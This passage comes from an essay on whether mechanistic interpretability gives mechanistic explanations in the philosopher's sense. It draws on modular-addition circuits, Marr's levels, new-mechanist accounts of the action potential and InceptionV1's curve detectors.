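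Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention weights. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs in the constant-attention network, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, but not in the network with ordinary attention.

The researchers then cut the constant-attention network down to one circle at a time. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. It got 32.8% of all sums right with only the strongest circle and 91.4% with three circles. Two inputs that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another, so using several circles corrects most of the errors. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores of the one-circle versions, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

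Another test used gradients, which measure how a score changes when an input changes slightly. The Pizza's midpoint depends only on the sum of the two input points, so the same small change to either should have the same effect. The Clock multiplies the inputs, so the effects should generally differ. On a measure where 100% means identical gradients, the constant-attention network scored 99.4% and the ordinary network scored 33.4%.

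This is close to how Marr distinguished algorithms. He wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach their limits or lack important information, and he used such evidence to reject his own first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. His second theory proposed a different algorithm for the same computation.

The architecture affects which algorithm a network learns. Constant attention cannot multiply the inputs as the Clock requires, but the Pizza needs only absolute values, which a pair of ordinary neurons can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, they saw sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

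The two algorithms compute the same function if we count only the chosen answer as the output. Their scores differ, so researchers could often tell them apart without looking inside the network. Two algorithms that also produced identical scores would be harder to distinguish.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

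The ordinary theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets. Mathematicians call these evenly spaced sets cosets.

The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, and a prime such as 113 has none. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 14, numbers eight apart are neighbours, so the approximate coset around 17 includes 9 and 25, which is why 25 nearly got the highest score in the example above. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that scores well at every frequency.

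They prove that if a first-layer neuron's response follows a simple wave, the neuron becomes active only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In experiments on networks with one to four layers, replacing neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy. The later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first layer. The theory also offers an account of how simple neurons produce the products that Nanda and colleagues had found.

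This does not refute Zhong and colleagues, since McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different. They in effect treat the difference as one of implementation. They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of links, which one programmer might write with a queue and another with a linked list.

Marr's framework does not specify how much detail an algorithm must include. The abstract version is better for predicting how many frequencies a network will learn as the modulus grows, but predicting which sums a network will get wrong when it has only one circle left requires knowing whether it adds angles or takes midpoints. The Clock and the Pizza fail differently, so by Marr's test they are different algorithms, even if they share a more general strategy.

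*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that networks mostly form discs in their first layer, the shape associated with the Pizza, whether their attention is constant or ordinary. The pure Clock may therefore be less common than the 2023 results suggested. The circles themselves are a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, according to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026).

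### Is an algorithm a mechanistic explanation?

Philosophers of psychology have long argued over a similar question about minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, Jerry Fodor contrasted functional explanations in psychology with mechanistic ones as early as 1968. A functional analysis explains a complex capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, without specifying the physical parts responsible.

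A classic example is a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1969. He gave people a list of numbers, then asked whether a test number had been on it. "Yes" and "no" answers took equally long. Sternberg explained this without referring to neurons. He inferred that people checked every number on the list before answering, since stopping at a match would have made "yes" answers faster on average.

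In 2011 the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that functional analyses are incomplete sketches of mechanisms. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini's announcement of their paper, calls them "just elliptical mechanistic explanations." Something has to perform each activity, so describing only the activities leaves out part of what the behaviour depends on. Adding the missing parts turns the analysis into a full mechanistic explanation, so on their view the two are not different kinds of explanation.

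Several philosophers disagree. Barrett's *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation* defends the older view that the two are distinct. Rumana (2025) reports in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* that critics often appeal to multiple realisation, the possibility that very different physical systems could carry out the same steps. If they can, a functional analysis may hold for all of them because it leaves out their parts. Lawrence Shapiro argues that Sternberg's explanation already answers the question Sternberg asked, and that naming the brain regions involved would not improve it.

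In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis distinguishes Piccinini and Craver's claim that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation from their claim that it is an unsatisfactory one. One can accept the first without the second, by granting that the Clock describes a mechanism in outline but holding that some questions need only an outline. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* argues that Piccinini and Craver's case for calling functional analyses "sketches" rests on views about what such analyses ought to be.

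Rumana defends the sketch argument only for a full explanation of one particular event, which has to cover everything that made a difference, including the parts. She concedes that it fails for general types of behaviour, which systems with different parts may produce through the same steps.

Her distinction works well for modular addition. One-circle Pizza networks fail on inputs that sit opposite each other because the midpoint lies at the centre, where the slices meet. This explanation holds whichever neurons do the calculation. McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm is more general still, and it covers many architectures only because it leaves out how each one carries out the steps. But the trigonometric identities are only a sketch of how Nanda and colleagues' network came to answer 17 on a particular run. A full explanation has to include what the embedding, the heads and the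 groups of neurons contributed.

Nanda and colleagues provided much of that answer by assigning each step to a part of the network and using interventions to test whether the behaviour depended on that part. This goes further than Sternberg could with response times, and further than the algorithmic reading strictly requires. By Piccinini and Craver's standard, the 2023 account is weakest at the step where neurons compute the products, because it identified the neurons and the products but not how the neurons computed them.

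Rumana also raises a deeper problem about the tasks that functional analysis in psychology depends on. A task determines what counts as a correct response. If tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, she argues, functional analysis includes something that no description of a mechanism provides. In modular addition the task does seem independent, since 17 is the right answer to 70 + 60 even if a network outputs 25. A defender of the sketch view could reply that we use arithmetic to judge whether the network succeeded and the mechanism to explain how it reached its answer. Rumana leaves the dispute open because it depends on which account of tasks is correct.

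### Marr's levels are not levels of mechanism

"Level" means something different in Marr's scheme than it does in descriptions of mechanisms. Craver, in *Levels*, recommends asking what a scheme sorts into levels and what makes one item higher than another. Levels of mechanism sort the parts of a system, and an item is lower if it is a component of the mechanism above it. Marr's levels sort descriptions, and all three can be about the same thing. His algorithmic level is therefore not a lower level of a mechanism just because it sits below the computational level.

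The transformer that adds modulo 113 shows the difference. In the table below, each row covers one part of what the row above it covers, and the columns within a row describe the same thing in different ways.

| Part of the network | What it computes | How it does so | What realises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | The sum of two numbers modulo 113 | Turns numbers into angles, adds the angles and scores each answer | The embedding, four heads, 512 neurons and the output weights |
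| The 44 neurons of frequency 14 | That frequency's contribution to the scores | Combine sines and cosines of the two inputs | The neurons' incoming and outgoing weights |
| One of those neurons | A single wave-like response to the two inputs | Adds up weighted inputs and turns negative totals into zero | The neuron's own weights |

One could remove the 44 neurons and leave the rest of the network in place, but the Clock can't be removed without changing the weights. It is an algorithm, not a part of the network in the way that the neurons are. Algorithm and implementation are hard to tell apart in some places, such as the bottom row, where the last two columns are nearly the same because the procedure a single neuron follows is hardly more abstract than its weights.

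Marr's scheme also always has three levels, while the number of levels in a mechanism depends on how many times its parts divide into smaller parts. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* criticises Marr's approach for this reason, pointing out that brains and computers both contain many layers of systems built from smaller systems.

Marr's levels can still help explain mechanisms. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, treat them as three perspectives that researchers need to understand one mechanism. For instance, the computational perspective shows how the mechanism works within its wider environment. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, other mechanists regard levels of analysis as different abstractions within a single model.

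The distinction changes what a researcher has to show. Discovering that a network uses the Clock describes the whole network more precisely but does not identify any of its parts. To move down a level of mechanism, the researcher would have to pick out a component and show what it contributes to the sum, as Nanda and colleagues did with the neurons of frequency 14.

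## What do philosophers of science require of a mechanistic explanation?

The philosophical reading of "mechanistic" comes from the new mechanists, philosophers who since the 1990s have studied how biologists and neuroscientists explain things. They often use the example of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell.

At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. When a pulse begins, positively charged sodium ions rush in and briefly make the inside positive. Potassium ions then flow out, the voltage drops below its resting value, and for a short time the cell is harder to excite. Scientists could describe and predict this sequence very accurately before they could explain all of it.

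### Definitions of a mechanism

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as ions and proteins, and activities are what they do, such as binding, turning or repelling. The definition includes both because an entity causes change only by doing something, as when penicillin cures pneumonia, and an activity needs an entity to perform it.

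Their main example is how sodium enters the cell through sodium channels, which are proteins in the cell's membrane. One section of each channel is shaped like a corkscrew and carries evenly spaced positive charges. As the pulse spreads along the cell, the inside of the membrane becomes less negative, which pushes these charges outwards. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. Other sections of the protein then bend into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow through, and the voltage rises.

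Each stage brings about the next through an activity that biologists understand. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, every arrow has to stand for a specific activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is. The explanation doesn't have to go down to fundamental physics, though. Machamer and colleagues point out that each field treats some entities and activities as basic, and neurobiologists rarely go below molecules and chemical bonds.

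In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because it draws attention to the part acted upon, such as the molecule that an enzyme changes. They also worry that defining mechanisms by a start and a finish suggests that their steps run in a straight line, when many contain loops. For example, when a cell makes more of the molecule acetyl-CoA than it can use, the surplus slows an enzyme at an earlier step in its production.

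A more recent definition, in Craver, Glennan and Povich's *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, requires only entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. A mechanism is therefore always the mechanism of a phenomenon, such as a worm backing away when someone touches its head, and not of an object, such as the worm itself.

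These definitions differ only slightly. Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* finds a rough consensus that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon, and that a mechanistic explanation gives information about that mechanism. According to Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem*, the new mechanists also deny that a mechanism has to be a machine. It needs no designer or purpose, and its parts can be spread out and lack clear boundaries.

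### Laws and descriptions

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the relevant circumstances. This view had well-known problems. Given the position of the sun, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Hochstein also mentions a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. A true generalisation covers his case, but the pills have nothing to do with the result.

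In biology, a law is often what needs explaining. Bechtel and Abrahamsen discuss the fixed one-to-three ratio between the oxygen cells consume in the last stage of respiration and the ATP (a molecule that stores energy) they produce. Even if this ratio is a law, it only summarises many cases. The ratio holds because the chain of reactions that consumes the oxygen includes three steps at which the cell makes ATP.

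Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the action potential is a much harder case for the new mechanists. Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, calls it an "apparent dream case" of explanation by laws. They based it partly on laws of physics and chemistry, and summed it up in one equation for the current across the membrane:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V-V_K) + G_{Na}\, m^3 h\,(V-V_{Na}) + G_l (V-V_l)$$

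Here $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value, and $C_M$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and all other ions. Each $G$ is a maximum conductance, a measure of how easily the ions can cross, and each bracket is the difference between $V$ and the voltage at which those ions have no net flow. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$, which range from 0 to 1 and change with voltage and time, set how much of the maximum conductance is available at any moment. If $m$ were 0.5 and $h$ were 0.6, the sodium conductance would be 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5%, of its maximum.

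Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the pulse's shape, height, threshold and speed, as well as the period afterwards when the cell is hard to excite. Yet they denied having explained why the conductances change. They had a possible mechanism in mind, in which $m^3h$ was the probability that three particles had moved into position in the membrane and a fourth was not blocking the way. But they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", because very different equations would probably have worked just as well. They gave sodium two variables rather than one simply because this made the curves easier to fit.

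Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), argues that Hodgkin and Huxley were right that their equations for $n$, $m$ and $h$ describe the conductance changes without explaining them. He compares their model to Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which predicted where the planets would appear in the sky but did not explain why they moved. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk has remarked that a lookup table could have replaced the equations.

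The equations relate conductance to voltage, but Craver argues that an equation does not specify which variable is the cause. The formula for a pendulum lets us calculate the period from the length or the length from the period, but the length is a cause of the period, not the reverse.

He also argues that knowing the mechanism is more useful in practice than having only a description, because someone who knows the mechanism can tell when a regularity will break down. He illustrates this with experiments by Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end further from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was harmless, they kept doing this, apparently because they had learned a rule that worked but not why it worked.

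### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this criticism into a general requirement. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if one can plausibly map it onto the mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those features.

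Hodgkin and Huxley's model met part of this requirement in 1952. The voltage and the ionic currents were real properties of the membrane that experimenters could measure, but $n$, $m$ and $h$ did not correspond to anything that anyone had identified. Some aspects of the equations later turned out to match features of the ion channels, though imperfectly, and Craver regards the match as luck.

Several philosophers think Craver underrates the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, argues that the model deliberately leaves out molecular details to explain the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of many small events. *Potential Controversies* (2017) rejects Craver's interpretation of what Hodgkin and Huxley wrote and defends their model as a causal one.

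Much of this disagreement depends on which phenomenon the model is supposed to explain. The model can explain much about why the pulse has its particular shape, because the shape follows from the ionic currents. Craver grants that the equations "carry considerable explanatory weight" once we add what scientists know about membranes and channels. But the 1952 model provides only a well-fitted curve for how the conductances change, and doesn't explain why they change that way.

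A more general objection is that some good explanations are not mechanistic. Lauren Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation* (2015), disputes the mapping requirement for mathematical models in neuroscience, and *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* makes a similar case for models of cognition. Mazviita Chirimuuta gives the example of a model that explains why neurons are arranged in a certain way by showing that the arrangement encodes information efficiently, without breaking a mechanism down into its parts. As Hochstein reports, Kaplan and Craver replied in 2020 that these models also describe mechanisms, only more abstractly.

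These critics may be right about explanation in general, but they give little reason to call the models they defend mechanistic. The mapping requirement is therefore easier to defend as a test of whether a model is mechanistic than as a test of whether it explains anything.

### How-possibly and how-actually models

A model can describe parts and activities in detail and still be wrong about the system. A slide rule multiplies by sliding two logarithmic scales past each other, so a detailed description of one would be a wrong model of how most people multiply. Craver calls a model *how-possibly* if it describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, but there isn't good evidence that the system contains that mechanism. A *how-actually* model describes the parts, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon in the real system. Between them are *how-plausibly* models, which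 fit what researchers already know about the system.

Machamer and colleagues describe a how-plausibly model that failed. In 1954 James Watson suggested that RNA has a row of differently shaped holes, each fitting a particular amino acid, so the order of the holes determines the order of amino acids in a protein. Such holes could have put the amino acids in order, and there was evidence that RNA was involved. But biologists then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA was, hardly differed between species whose DNA differed a great deal, so it could not have supplied enough different sequences of holes. The order actually comes from another molecule, messenger RNA, through weak chemical bonds.

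Ion channels, by contrast, went from speculation to accepted fact. Bertil Hille, who helped establish that they exist, recalled that between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists at the Biophysical Society's meetings would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. Researchers gradually ruled out the alternatives. One clue was a tiny movement of charge that accompanies the opening of a sodium channel and seems to play no role in the cell's electrical activity. According to Craver, the amount of charge exactly equals what the turning corkscrew would move.

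Craver applies the distinction to philosophers who describe explanation as reverse engineering, including Daniel Dennett, who used the phrase for cognitive science in 1994. Craver objects that their accounts cannot yet distinguish a procedure that would produce the behaviour from the one the system follows. The same objection applies to the algorithmic reading of "mechanistic". For example, the Clock algorithm is only a how-possibly model of the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied, because it would give the right sums but the network used the Pizza algorithm.

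### Does the mechanism explain, or does the model?

New mechanists also disagree about what an explanation is. Craver defends the *ontic* view, on which the mechanism in the world does the explaining. Hochstein cites an example from Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), in which a cut brake line and a drunk driver explain a car crash whether or not anyone mentions them. Bechtel writes that "mechanisms do not explain themselves" and defends the *epistemic* view, on which an explanation is a representation that scientists build, such as a description, a diagram or a simulation.

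Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that scientists sometimes explain a phenomenon by a mechanism that does not exist. In 1954, for example, Watson offered an explanation that relied on nonexistent holes in RNA, and although it was false, it was still an explanation. They also argue that many mechanisms operated long before scientists discovered them and used them to explain anything. Defenders of the ontic view reply that we can judge whether an explanation is right only by comparing it with the actual mechanism.

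That reply does little to weaken the argument, because Bechtel and Abrahamsen also hold that a correct model accurately describes the real mechanism. Both views would rule out Watson's holes for the same reason. They differ more over a description that is accurate but too large for anyone to understand. Craver accepts that an ideally complete model would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings", but on the ontic view this is a human limitation, and the explanation exists regardless.

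Suppose trained networks contain mechanisms. On the ontic view, the explanation of an output is already in the network, and researchers have to find it. On the epistemic view, nobody has explained the output until someone builds a model of the mechanism that people can reason with. On that view, Elhage and colleagues' huge tables for a one-layer transformer would be at best raw material for an explanation.

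### How scientists discover mechanisms

Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) was one of the founding works of the new mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its account of discovery as "grounded in reverse engineering methods such as decomposition and localization."

Decomposition means dividing a system, physically or in thought, into parts or operations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that one field often identifies the parts while another identifies the operations. George Palade used an electron microscope to discover in 1952 that the mitochondrion, a small structure inside cells, has a folded inner membrane, but nobody knew what the folds did until several years later. Researchers look for *working parts*, which each perform an operation that helps explain what the system does. Tiny cubes cut from a cell would not be working parts, because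 they would not each perform such an operation.

Localisation means assigning an operation to a part. Cell biologists traced the first stage of respiration to the fluid outside the mitochondrion, the next to the mitochondrion's interior and the last to the folds of its inner membrane. Successfully matching an operation to a part is evidence that both exist. In 1949 Palade and Albert Claude argued that another structure, the Golgi apparatus, was only an artefact of the way biologists prepared cells for the microscope. They had produced similar shapes from materials much like the stains biologists used. Palade dropped his doubts after he found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for release.

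The final step, recomposition, is to put the parts and operations back together in a model and check that they would jointly produce the phenomenon. People often do this by imagining a diagram in motion, but they are not very good at it. Mary Hegarty found that people reasoning about pulley systems worked through the pulleys one at a time, although the real pulleys all move at once. For complicated mechanisms, scientists therefore use scale models, equations or computer simulations.

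Craver mentions a more direct test, in which researchers insert a simulation of one part's behaviour into a living system and see whether the rest of the system behaves as before. Nanda and colleagues used much the same logic when they replaced neurons' activations with values from their formulas.

A mechanistic explanation applies at first only to the system that was studied. For example, researchers worked on the squid's giant nerve fibre because its size made experiments easy, and they then had to find out how far the results held elsewhere. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that a mechanism can vary even between the liver and heart cells of the same cow. A law applies automatically to every case that meets its conditions, but to generalise a mechanistic explanation, researchers have to find out which parts and operations other systems share.

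### A checklist for mechanistic explanations

Craver gives what he calls a preliminary and incomplete checklist for judging mechanistic explanations. The five requirements below draw mainly on it.

1. Researchers have characterised the phenomenon. They need to know when it occurs, what prevents it, what alters it and how it behaves in unusual conditions. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, stops action potentials, and a good explanation accounts for this as well as for the normal pulse. Two models can agree about normal conditions and disagree about everything else.

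2. The parts are real, and researchers have identified them independently of the hypothesis under test. Several unrelated techniques should detect the same part. Biochemists can purify and sequence ion channels, for example, and physiologists can record the current through a single one. The part should also exist in the conditions that the explanation is about, and not only in a contrived experiment.

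3. The explanation specifies what the parts do and how they are organised. Words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide an activity that nobody understands. A reliable correlation is not enough either, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but moving the needle won't cause one. Organisation includes the position and timing of the parts, such as where sodium channels are densest and how long they stay open.

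4. Each part is constitutively relevant, which means that it belongs to the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. A nerve cell's DNA is inside the cell but is not part of the mechanism that gives the pulse its shape. Experiments can provide evidence of relevance, for instance by changing a part and observing what happens to the behaviour of the whole.

5. Whatever the explanation leaves out makes no difference to the phenomenon. The question that people ask determines how much detail they need, but on Craver's view it is an objective fact whether a given detail is relevant to that question. An explanation of the action potential can safely ignore the membrane around the cell's nucleus. If it ignored the potassium channels, it could not fully explain how the voltage falls again.

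## Can a trained neural network contain mechanisms in that sense?

The new mechanists developed their account for cells and brains, and it does not obviously fit computer programs. Several philosophers and interpretability researchers have argued that it does fit trained neural networks.

### Studying networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, propose that researchers should investigate sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists investigate organisms. Engineers usually know how an artefact works because they designed each part for a job. But a neural network's organisation comes from training, so researchers have to study the trained network to discover how it is organised.

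Most research on explainable AI instead matches a separate tool to each situation. One popular tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour to show which parts of an input mattered most for a decision. Kästner and Crook accept that such tools are useful, but argue that they do not show how a network's parts work together and so give little idea of what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

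Their example is CLIP, an image model that researchers studied in 2021. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this, and a tool that highlighted the label would not have explained why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers could explain the mistake once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words.

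This advice about method is useful only if networks have parts with distinct roles. Kästner and Crook's main evidence for such parts is a circuit that detects curves.

### The curve circuit

The circuit belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that OpenAI's Circuits researchers analyzed. It is a convolutional network, which means it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and computes how well the image matches each filter at each position. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to more complicated patterns.

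At the time, researchers disagreed about whether the features inside networks correspond to meaningful properties of images, but widely agreed that the first layer often contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* explains that curves seemed only a modest step beyond edges, and that artificial curves were easy to generate for tests.

The researchers began with feature visualisation, which generates an image to make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. They used it on the neurons in the first five convolutional layers, labelled what they saw and sorted the neurons into families, such as those for lines, colour contrasts and curves. Layer 3b contained a family of ten curve detectors.

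Visualisations can mislead, because researchers choose the settings and may see what they expect. The team therefore checked how the neurons responded to natural images. The neurons might still have recognised only a limited set of curved objects, so the team also tested them on synthetic curves. The neurons responded regardless of the curve's colour and whether the shape was filled in.

Next, the researchers followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors, layer by layer, to the input. They found that Gabor filters combine into rough "proto-lines", which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into the full curve detectors. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Many of its neurons detect the same pattern at different orientations, so one description covers a whole family of neurons.

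Finally, *Curve Circuits* (2021) rebuilt the circuit, a step philosophers would call recomposition. One researcher set the weights of a new network by hand, following the description of the circuit rather than copying InceptionV1's weights. The team then showed both networks synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations, and the handmade neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did.

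Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilding a severe test, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo for a test that a hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The match in responses may not be such a strong test by itself. The Clock and the Pizza compute the same sums by different procedures, and a hand-made network could likewise respond like InceptionV1 while working differently. The match shows only that this organisation *can* detect curves, which makes it a how-possibly model. The researchers had already traced the organisation in InceptionV1's own weights, which is better evidence that the network has it.

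Their list of parts was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found more curve detectors, which researchers had not noticed by examining single neurons. These filled gaps in the original family. They add to the 2021 account without casting doubt on the parts it already contained.

### Entities and activities

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) applies Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition directly to image classifiers. The entities are neurons, filters, layers and circuits. The activities include sliding a filter over an image, setting negative values to zero, and pooling, which merges the outputs of neighbouring neurons. The process starts with an image and a set of weights, and finishes when the network converts its final scores into a probability for each label. The changes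 are regular because the same image and weights always produce the same result.

Rabiza finds levels of mechanism too. Filters produce maps of where a feature occurs in the image, and these maps contribute to the classification.

His list of activities also includes backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights during training. But backpropagation is part of the mechanism of learning, and a trained network can classify a photograph without it.

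The definition is almost too easy to satisfy at this general level. Even a network with random weights, which cannot recognise anything, has neurons and layers that perform arithmetic in a fixed order. The curve circuit is a more informative example because its parts have specific roles in a specific task.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a strict definition that requires an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

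A *model-level* explanation is about the network alone. A language model only produces probabilities for the next token. A chatbot adds software that picks a token, and often search tools or other models. An explanation that draws on these additions, or on the reasoning a chatbot writes out before its answer, is about the system, so it is not model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that one could explain a whole system mechanistically, and that the field focuses on networks partly by historical accident. They also see a drawback to this focus, since people use systems, and several interacting AI agents may do things that nobody could foresee from studying one network.

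An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a 2023 explanation of grokking outside the definition because it relies on a hypothetical measure of how efficient circuits are. Their use of "ontic" differs from Craver's, whose ontic view is about what an explanation is, so even Bechtel could accept this condition.

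A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. This excludes three other kinds of explanation:

- correlations, such as predicting high ice cream sales from reports of shark attacks
- purposes, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood
- general laws, such as saying that a rod got longer because metals expand when heated

The explanation of the rod's expansion becomes causal-mechanistic if we add that heat makes the rod's atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. An explanation that only names a real component, such as "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms", is ontic but not causal-mechanistic, because it leaves out the steps between cause and effect.

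Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define *falsifiable* separately. In the usual sense, which comes from Karl Popper, a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The claim that certain neurons detect curves of any colour is falsifiable because the neurons might not have responded to the synthetic curves. The claim that "these neurons help the network understand shapes" is so vague that hardly any result would conflict with it.

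The curve circuit does well on all four conditions if the phenomenon to be explained is curve detection. Its steps end at the curve detectors, so it cannot explain why InceptionV1 labels a particular photograph "car".

Showing that an explanation is ontic is harder for features than for pens and bottles, because nobody can look inside a network and see a feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons, which is that if electrons did not exist, the success of the theories that mention them would be a miracle. Similarly, if an explanation accurately predicts a network's activations at every layer, and interventions show that the network uses those activations as the explanation claims, it would be a strange coincidence if the features were not there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition may pass this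 test. They acknowledge that other explanations are less accurate layer by layer, so the argument is weaker for those.

### Is a network only a mathematical object?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as mathematical objects, "inherently abstract rather than physical systems", which is in some tension with their claim that ontic explanations consist of real, physical entities. Mathematical objects do not cause anything; the number three, for example, does not cause its square to be nine. If a network is just a function, its neurons have no effects, and the only causes are in the computer that runs it.

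Rabiza considers this objection from the point of view of a strict mechanist, who wants an explanation to include every causally relevant part. Computers normally simulate a network by multiplying large tables of numbers, so except on some specialised chips, individual neurons have no corresponding physical components. A description of the network therefore seems to leave out all the causally relevant parts.

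He offers two replies. One is that a description of a network is a mechanism sketch in Piccinini and Craver's sense. The description omits the hardware but still constrains it, because a machine can carry out the calculation only if it has enough distinct states and responds to them differently.

The other reply is that a network is a *functional mechanism*, whose components have functions even if we define them purely mathematically. Rabiza takes this idea from Piccinini, who discusses the Turing machine, a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The functions and organisation of the tape and the device that moves along it explain what the machine computes, even if nobody ever builds one.

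The second reply is less convincing, because an unbuilt machine does nothing that needs a causal explanation. The first is better, especially if we distinguish the function from a computer running it. A running network is a physical process. If a researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero, the computer stores a different number, which changes what happens in the hardware afterwards. The neuron has no fixed place on the chip, but new mechanists already accept parts that are spread out and lack clear boundaries.

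An explanation can also usually ignore the hardware because, by Craver's own standard, it may omit whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon. InceptionV1 should respond to a curve in practically the same way on two different kinds of chip. Rabiza notes an exception for speed. If a self-driving car fails to recognise something in time because its processor is too slow, the explanation has to mention the processor.

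Rabiza leaves the metaphysical question open and claims only that there are good reasons to treat networks "as if they were mechanisms." The objection is about what networks are. No experiment on InceptionV1 could settle it, because both sides could accept every result.

### What if no part has its own job?

Even if a running network is a physical process with causes and effects, it might not have useful parts. Each ability could depend on tiny contributions from almost every weight, so that no neuron or group of neurons had an identifiable function. The network would then be a mechanism only in the weak sense that also applies to a network with random weights.

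Kästner and Crook agree that a network's functions often don't correspond to its neurons or layers. They reply that a component can be any structure that serves a function, including a circuit or a pattern of activity across many neurons.

Rabiza describes such a case. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. A human evaluator who scored both blind found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

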